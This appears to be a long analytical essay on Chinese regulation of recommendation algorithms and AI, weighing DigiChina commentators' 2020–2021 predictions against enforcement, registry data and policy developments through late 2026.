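Elsewhere, CAC added requirements. Companies must now have a system for reviewing the ethics of their technology, though the rules do not specify who should do the review or by what standard. The competition article is only partly new, since the draft had already banned self-preferencing and "improper competition".

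Creemers expected the 1996 cap on fines to rise "in the foreseeable future", because legislators had recently revised the Administrative Punishment Law. Four months later, the final rules more than tripled the maximum fine, to about $15,000.

### Two errors in the English draft

Article 12 lists methods companies should use to avoid harmful effects on users. DigiChina translates one of them, 内容去重, as "content de-weighting". 重 can mean "weight" or "repeat", depending on its pronunciation, but 去重 is the ordinary term for removing duplicates. China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1* correctly translates the term as "content deduplication".

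The next method in the article, 打散, means spreading similar items out. In 2025 remarks that Ganhuoku reposted, Douyin president Han Shangyou used the same word to describe how the app avoids showing too many similar videos together. Article 12 is therefore about repetitive feeds, but "de-weighting" suggests that CAC wanted companies to push certain content down the rankings, which sounds more like censorship. The translation of the final rules still contains the mistake.

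The second error is in Article 20, which requires companies to cancel their filing at least 30 working days before they end a service (终止服务三十个工作日前). DigiChina translated this as "within 30 working days of ceasing services", which most readers would take to mean after the service ends.

This also affects the comparison with the final rules, in which CAC dropped a requirement for advance notice and let companies report a closure up to 20 working days after it happened. In English, CAC seems instead to have shortened a deadline from 30 days to 20.

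### The registry

CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022, including algorithms from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the public entries were usually a single page and contained almost no meaningful detail. Weibo's entry for its trending list, for example, describes a formula that an outsider could have guessed, which adds measures of search, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

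Sheehan and Du found screenshots in the registry's user manual showing that companies must also list the datasets used to train a model, state whether it uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. None of this information is public. Based on the manual, the registry does not appear to give officials access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it would.

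It was unclear whether CAC could make good use of the information. Sheehan and Du cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was a useful first step, because it could help officials see what they did not know and what to ask for next.

The registry has since grown mainly through generative AI, which Article 2 already covered. By April 2025 it listed 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies and was adding 250 to 300 a month, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, which used data the consultancy Trivium collected from CAC records.

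CAC runs a separate filing system for generative AI services under rules specific to them. In January and February 2026, 48 new services completed that process (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026).

Specialists disagree about whether registration has become a form of licensing for generative AI. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who cited lawyers as observing that many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice begun to treat registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, chatbot companies face a stricter system than the one in the 2021 draft, under which Douyin could launch before filing.

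### Enforcement to 2026

By mid-March 2022, Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat let users turn off their recommendation algorithms, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022).

In November 2024 the four agencies behind the final rules began a campaign that ran until 14 February 2025. Its targets included manipulated trending lists, the treatment of gig workers, price discrimination and "information cocoons", in which people see only what matches their existing interests. *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, by Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao, explained that the agencies' checklist covered the management of user tags and the results of measures against addiction. Fortune (2024) reported that shares in the delivery company Meituan fell 3.0% on the Monday after the announcement, though Alibaba's rose.

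CAC announced the results in May 2025. Douyin had added a tool that lets users see what they have recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the social e-commerce app Xiaohongshu had added an "Explore More" button. But a CAC official admitted that some features were not working well and that feeds still fell short of public expectations, according to *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025). Meituan promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025, according to *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (Wang, 2025).

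Companies were slower to explain their algorithms. Douyin did not open a website explaining its algorithm's principles until 30 March 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). The duty to publish such principles had by then been in force for three years. The site had more than two million visits in less than a year, and Douyin later added an interactive demonstration, according to Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序*.

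In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and workings of their algorithms (MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025)). The final rules already required nearly the same disclosures, so compliance had probably been poor.

CAC does not always rely on the algorithm rules when it acts against a feed or list. In September 2025 it took action against Weibo and the video app Kuaishou for filling their trending lists with celebrity gossip and trivia (Li, *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*, 2025). The Kuaishou notice cites the separate rules on online content and unnamed "other relevant regulations" (GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case*, 2025). A few days later, CAC warned the news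 app Toutiao, ordered it to correct similar problems, and called for strict penalties for the people responsible (GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case*, 2025).

The newest measure is a "negative list" for the algorithms of food delivery and other lifestyle services. CAC held a meeting on a trial of the list in February 2026 and reported the first results on 8 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026).

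### Who turns personalization off?

Neither CAC nor the large platforms appear to have published figures on how many people use the off switch, so Toner's prediction remains untested. The Diplomat made the same prediction in 2021, on the grounds that most users either like personalized feeds or would not bother to change them.

Zhang had a different view of what users want. Yicai Global's *China's Tech Regulators Strike Again* argues that many people decide personalization is not worth the loss of privacy if an app asks them. Article 15 does not require apps to ask, so personalization can stay on until a user finds the switch. Low use of the switch would therefore not prove that people are happy with their feeds.

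*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment that gave Douyin users an incentive to disable personalization for four weeks. Afterwards, they spent less time on the app than a control group, reported working or studying more efficiently, and had a more negative view of Douyin. A second group stopped using Douyin for four weeks, and their use did not change significantly afterwards. Turning off personalization can therefore affect users, but because these users had an incentive, the experiment cannot show how many people would do it on their own.

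*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a trial designed at Peking University that comes closer to addressing that question. The researchers planned to tell 800 Douyin users that switching off personalized recommendations could reduce overuse or broaden their sources of information, and to give 400 others unrelated information. Participants would upload screenshots to prove their settings. The researchers also planned to study why some people might turn personalization off and later back on.

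## What DigiChina's authors argued about China's approach

DigiChina's authors often disagreed about how China governs AI. In articles published two days apart in January 2020, Karman Lucero warned that tighter Party control might leave officials unable to write rules for AI, but Thomas Lehmann thought the Beijing AI Principles could help guide such rules. In the August 2021 commentary, Toner doubted that several of CAC's draft rules would work, while Triolo thought regulators would no longer let technology get ahead of them.

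### The Beijing principles as a "map"

Lehmann, writing for DigiChina, called the Beijing AI Principles "a potential map" for regulation. State Council plans such as the AIDP usually give a general direction and leave the details to ministries and local governments. Lehmann thought BAAI could work out how to apply the "still vague" principles to real products because it brought together officials, academics and companies, and that regulators could then build on the results.

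Lehmann's claim is hard to test because the principles are vague. Almost any later rule on AI will resemble a text that asks for fair, safe and controllable systems. Lehmann also hedged by writing that "these or other principles" could provide the map.

The best test is the Ethical Norms, which the expert committee that wrote the Governance Principles published on 25 September 2021. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) presents them in English. The committee states in the first sentence that the norms implement the AIDP and the Governance Principles. The document contains six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

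Some of these provisions are much more precise than the 2019 principles. People should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop the system. Under Articles 16 and 17 of the Chinese text, suppliers should tell users when a product uses AI, and prepare plans for emergencies and for compensating losses.

The Governance Principles therefore led to something more detailed. But the same committee wrote both texts, and the second, a set of norms, is not regulation either. CSET points out that the norms have no penalties or means of enforcement, and the OECD lists them as non-binding. They also came out four weeks after CAC's draft algorithm rules, so CAC can hardly have based that draft on the published norms.

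The evidence that the Beijing text influenced the norms is weaker still. Although BAAI and the committee shared two members, the committee does not mention the Beijing text in the norms. The norms call for harmony between people and machines, but that idea was already in the Governance Principles. They have no counterpart to the Beijing text's most distinctive clause, on research into AGI and superintelligence.

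Ethics review is closer to what Lehmann had in mind. China's industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures for ethics review on 2 April 2026, according to the blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (b2fxxx, 2026). An earlier draft relied on review committees. It called for follow-up reviews at least once a year, or every six months for projects that needed a second review by experts (Digital Watch, *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*). Emergency reviews would normally take no more than 72 hours.

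According to Sheehan in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, the science ministry, which had set up the expert committee, pushed for AI ethics review committees. In this case principles became procedures, but it took seven years and, as far as is known, happened through ministries rather than BAAI.

### Lucero's prediction of paralysis

Lucero had already made a longer version of the argument in a law journal. In Lucero (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, the term is "institutional decay": as complexity and ambiguity grow, institutions get worse at sharing information and dividing up tasks. The shorter version, DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020), starts from the idea that governing a new technology takes room to experiment and make mistakes. Lucero gave several reasons why Chinese institutions were losing that room:

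- Officials were afraid. When the right course was unclear, it could seem safer to do nothing.
- At least fifteen central agencies had helped draft the AIDP, and Chinese agencies have a history of infighting. Giving a committee responsibility would not make them cooperate.
- In other countries, groups such as the AI Now Institute examined how algorithms affected people while legislatures were slow to act. Xi's crackdown on civil society had left Chinese groups too weak to do this.
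- Chinese courts had been changing, but mainly in ways that protected them from criticism. They might also face pressure not to hinder the Party's plans for AI.

As evidence, Lucero pointed out that China had no national law on the safety of self-driving vehicles, while 40 American states had passed laws or issued executive orders. "Smart" medical products were largely unregulated. Where laws did cover algorithms, the language was often too idealistic to apply, such as the Cybersecurity Law's requirement that network operators "respect social morality".

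Lucero admitted that nobody could say for certain why the rules were missing. The best objection to the argument is probably the simpler explanation that officials may have been following policy when they wrote no rules. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era", when the government deliberately regulated little so that companies could catch up with the United States.

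What happened next counts against Lucero's conclusion. The dates up to 2025 below come from Carnegie.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithm rules | Binding |
| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media | Binding |
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Binding; softer than the April draft |
| September 2025 | Labels for AI-generated content | Binding |
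| April 2026 | Ethics review measures | Trial version |
| August 2026 | Road traffic bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles | Draft before the legislature |
| November 2026 | National AI law | None yet |

Party control did not stop CAC from writing rules. Lucero had named CAC as an example of centralization because it reports directly to the Party's Central Committee. That position may have made it bolder, since an agency so close to the leadership has less reason to fear acting without approval. Rivalry between agencies may also have encouraged CAC to write rules, since doing so is one way for an agency to claim authority over a policy area. Carnegie describes CAC as having beaten its competitors to a leading role in technology policy.

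Some of Lucero's premises still hold up. According to Sheehan, China's leaders decided after ChatGPT appeared that a content regulator should not be mainly in charge of AI policy. They chose the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate it, probably in the second half of 2023. Sheehan warns that his account rests partly on what people told him, but if it is accurate, Lucero was right that the agencies needed someone to make them work together.

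Carnegie judged many provisions of the algorithm and deep synthesis rules too vague to enforce, including the duty to spread "positive energy".

The argument is stronger for laws than for departmental rules, which ministries can issue themselves. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, which China still lacked (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). Carnegie links the delay to another possible reason besides fear, the government's wish to help AI companies grow.

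Lucero's two examples turned out differently. The gap on self-driving vehicles lasted for years. The road traffic bill reached lawmakers only in August 2026 (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), and it was not among the laws that Xinhua listed as adopted on 6 November. In medicine, however, regulators and other government bodies had already issued about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria by 2021, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China. The study found AI regulation more advanced in healthcare than in other sectors.

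Lucero was right that independent groups were weak, but other people did some of their work. In 2019 users protested that the face-swapping app ZAO threatened their privacy, and regulators soon required labels on such content. In 2023 scholars held roundtables and published specific objections to CAC's draft rules on generative AI, while Baidu lobbied quietly. CAC accepted many of the proposed changes.

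Courts and similar bodies sometimes ruled against businesses in disputes involving AI. MERICS reports that a visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its use of facial recognition at the entrance and won. More recently, a labour arbitrator ruled that an employer could not dismiss someone because AI could now do the job, and Beijing's labour bureau publicized the case. Neither case involved a claim against the government.

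### Rights against companies, not against the state

Creemers had pointed to this limit in the DigiChina commentary in August 2021, noting that the draft algorithm rules covered internet services but were not meant to cover the government's own algorithms. He saw this as part of a trend in Chinese law, including the Personal Information Protection Law, in which legislators gave consumers and employees more rights against companies but took care not to give citizens "strong enforceable rights" against the state.

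Creemers's claim was about rights that people can enforce, so the fact that some of these laws also apply to the state does little to weaken it. The Personal Information Protection Law was due to cover government bodies, but when it was still a draft, MERICS argued that it was unlikely to limit surveillance because officials could always invoke national security or the public interest.

Article 7 of the Chinese text of the Ethical Norms tells those who manage AI, including people who make policy and supervise others, to respect privacy, freedom and dignity. It also forbids them to harm people's lawful rights by misusing power. Article 3 calls for respect for 人权, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights, which the committee had avoided in Principle I two years earlier. This language is stronger than any in the Governance Principles, but citizens cannot enforce it.

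Later policy mostly fits the pattern Creemers described. In 2025, for instance, China was planning digital IDs to verify people's identities online. Carnegie expected these to give companies less access to users' information and the government more.

Creemers also argued that the draft extended content control beyond censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which supplies it, to what people see first. He thought this was a natural step for CAC because the growing volume of online material had made selection more important. Carnegie similarly traces CAC's motives to a concern that recommendation algorithms could replace the official top stories with personalized ones.

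The same reasoning may explain why regulators later relaxed somewhat about chatbots. Carnegie notes that a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one person, while a social media post can reach millions.

Creemers saw political aims in the rules, but also a "paternalistic stance" on the morality of online services. He considered this stance largely absent in Europe and the United States. The bans on addictive design and on encouraging excessive spending support this reading, since neither has much to do with political control.

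### Would there be no regulatory lag?

Triolo ended his part of the August 2021 commentary by predicting that "regulatory lag will not happen" in data and AI algorithms in China. Large platforms, especially Alibaba and Tencent, had spread into many parts of the economy with little regulation, and their business practices had caused a backlash. Xi had also signalled that technology companies must benefit society, not just make profits. Triolo concluded from the recent "orgy of regulation" that officials would examine every part of the digital economy.

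This argument's weakness is its timing. Triolo wrote in the middle of what Carnegie calls the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022. The economy had recovered from the first lockdowns and Chinese leaders thought their AI companies had largely caught up, so strict rules seemed to carry little risk. Then ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies were behind, and by Carnegie's figures growth fell to 3.1% in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

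Regulators responded by becoming less strict. CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required training data and outputs to be true, accurate and objective, a standard no developer could meet. The July version was much milder. According to Sheehan, CAC also became more accommodating toward companies.

Even so, CAC published that draft only about five months after ChatGPT came out, and the final measures three months later. If lag means the time before any rule exists, Triolo was largely right about generative AI.

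If it means the time before a rule works, he was too optimistic. Sheehan describes Chinese regulators as addressing a problem in several rounds, each more precise than the last. The duty to label AI-generated content first appeared in the 2021 algorithm rules, but officials hardly enforced it then and did not finish working out the details until autumn 2025. Enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, partly because of the labels, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

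In another example, the labour ministry promised documents in January 2026 on how to respond to AI's effect on employment, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete.

Chinese institutions have acknowledged that regulation can lag. Less than a month after Triolo's comment, the expert committee used Article 21 of the Ethical Norms to ask users of AI to report gaps in the law and "regulatory lag" (监管滞后). In September 2026, a state newspaper used a subheading about technology "outpacing existing laws" in its report on the security minister's call for a system of AI risk controls (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)).

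Triolo called the rules a "message", so he may have been describing what regulators wanted companies to believe. His account is convincing as a description of regulators' intentions in 2021. It did not hold up as a forecast, because officials eased off when they feared that strict rules would hold back the industry.

### Reading the texts, and what they leave out

Three other specialists warned DigiChina's readers about common mistakes in interpreting China. Costigan (2020) interviewed them and Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, for *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*.

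Danit Gal, a researcher on AI ethics at Keio University in Japan, thought foreigners read the AIDP as a plan to control the world because this suited their interests. The Chinese researchers Gal knew saw things differently. Some, for example, wanted to build conscious AI because they thought AI without consciousness would not care about humans and would be more dangerous. Gal's account is useful evidence about researchers but weaker evidence about the government, which wrote the plan and may have other aims.

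Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, objected to the idea that Chinese people do not care about privacy. Polls showed that most internet users were worried about it. Similarly, MERICS reports that more than 70% of respondents to a 2019 survey were concerned about privacy violations from facial recognition.

Ding added that privacy in China meant only data security, meaning that companies should not lose people's data. This definition was too narrow even then, because the Governance Principles already included a right to withdraw authorization and the Joint Pledge covered how companies collect and use data.

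Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said that the authorities in Xinjiang combined biometric data with real-time monitoring to control Uyghurs and other minorities, and that "police cloud" systems elsewhere in China tracked and predicted dissent. Wang saw the same motive behind older methods, such as household registration and the files that the Party kept on individuals.

Wang's concerns show that an ethics text can leave out a lot. None of the eight Governance Principles, for example, deals with police surveillance. MERICS focused on this problem in its 2021 study, which found a large gap between principle and practice. It argued that the gap was especially wide in China because the Party puts political security above individual rights.

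MERICS also argued that companies would not close the gap themselves, because the government sets the rules, supports the industry and is often a major customer, which gives firms good reasons to build what the police want. A Megvii executive, for example, sat on the committee that wrote the Governance Principles, yet MERICS lists the company among those associated with software for tracking minorities. Megvii had also set up its own ethics committee, but one listed member said he had never joined.

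MERICS still found that many scholars in the ethics debate were sincere and that public anger had changed some rules, so it did not dismiss the debate as propaganda. This view was close to Gal's and Ding's, and its account of data protection closely matched the one Creemers gave two months later. MERICS was more sceptical than Lehmann that cooperation between companies and officials would produce good rules, because they also cooperated on surveillance.

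### Catastrophic risk

The risk of losing control of very advanced AI hardly comes up in these pieces from 2020 and 2021. Lehmann described the Beijing AI Principles as guidelines on "privacy, freedom, and rights" and did not mention their clause on AGI and superintelligence. Lucero worried about institutions, and the August 2021 commentary was about apps such as Douyin.

Scharre came closest. He compared military AI to automated stock trading, where mistakes can spread faster than any human could make them, and said that defence organizations underestimated the risk of accidents with their own systems. He wanted limits on autonomy so that failures would not be "catastrophic". But he was talking about armed forces in general, and the danger he described came from machines that lacked human judgment, not from machines that surpass people.

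The timing partly explains this. Before ChatGPT, according to Carnegie, Chinese leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of separate applications, such as facial and speech recognition. DigiChina's authors wrote about policies made with those applications in mind. Still, the Beijing clause had been public since May 2019, and Lehmann's article was an obvious place to discuss it.

By May 2025, Xi had told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and contributors to a DigiChina forum disagreed about what this meant. Singer called the statement Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Toner was struck by how little had changed. The official summary did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the expert who briefed the Politburo came from an older branch of the field.

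Wagner and Zhou took a position between these two. They thought Xi might have had extreme risks in mind but could not confirm it. They also noted that his call for monitoring and early warning resembled provisions in earlier texts, including the one for a risk-warning mechanism in Article 8 of the Ethical Norms.

The forum was also divided on AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China wanted to win by using AI across the economy and was not racing towards AGI. Triolo believed China's leaders saw falling behind as an existential threat, and wrote "game on for AI supremacy". Costigan expected officials to accept AGI as long as it was useful and had basic safeguards.

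In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly of "loss of control" of AI. In a later DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called this his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. The remark supports Singer's view that concern was growing, but Arcesati was not sure Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also be political.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a real change in tone. Lu suggested that the tone changed because Chinese models were approaching the frontier, which made it harder for officials to treat the dangers of the most powerful systems as distant, as they could when the models were behind. But Lu wrote that China still placed only "modest requirements" on the underlying models. More than a year earlier, Singer had expected regulation to be imminent.
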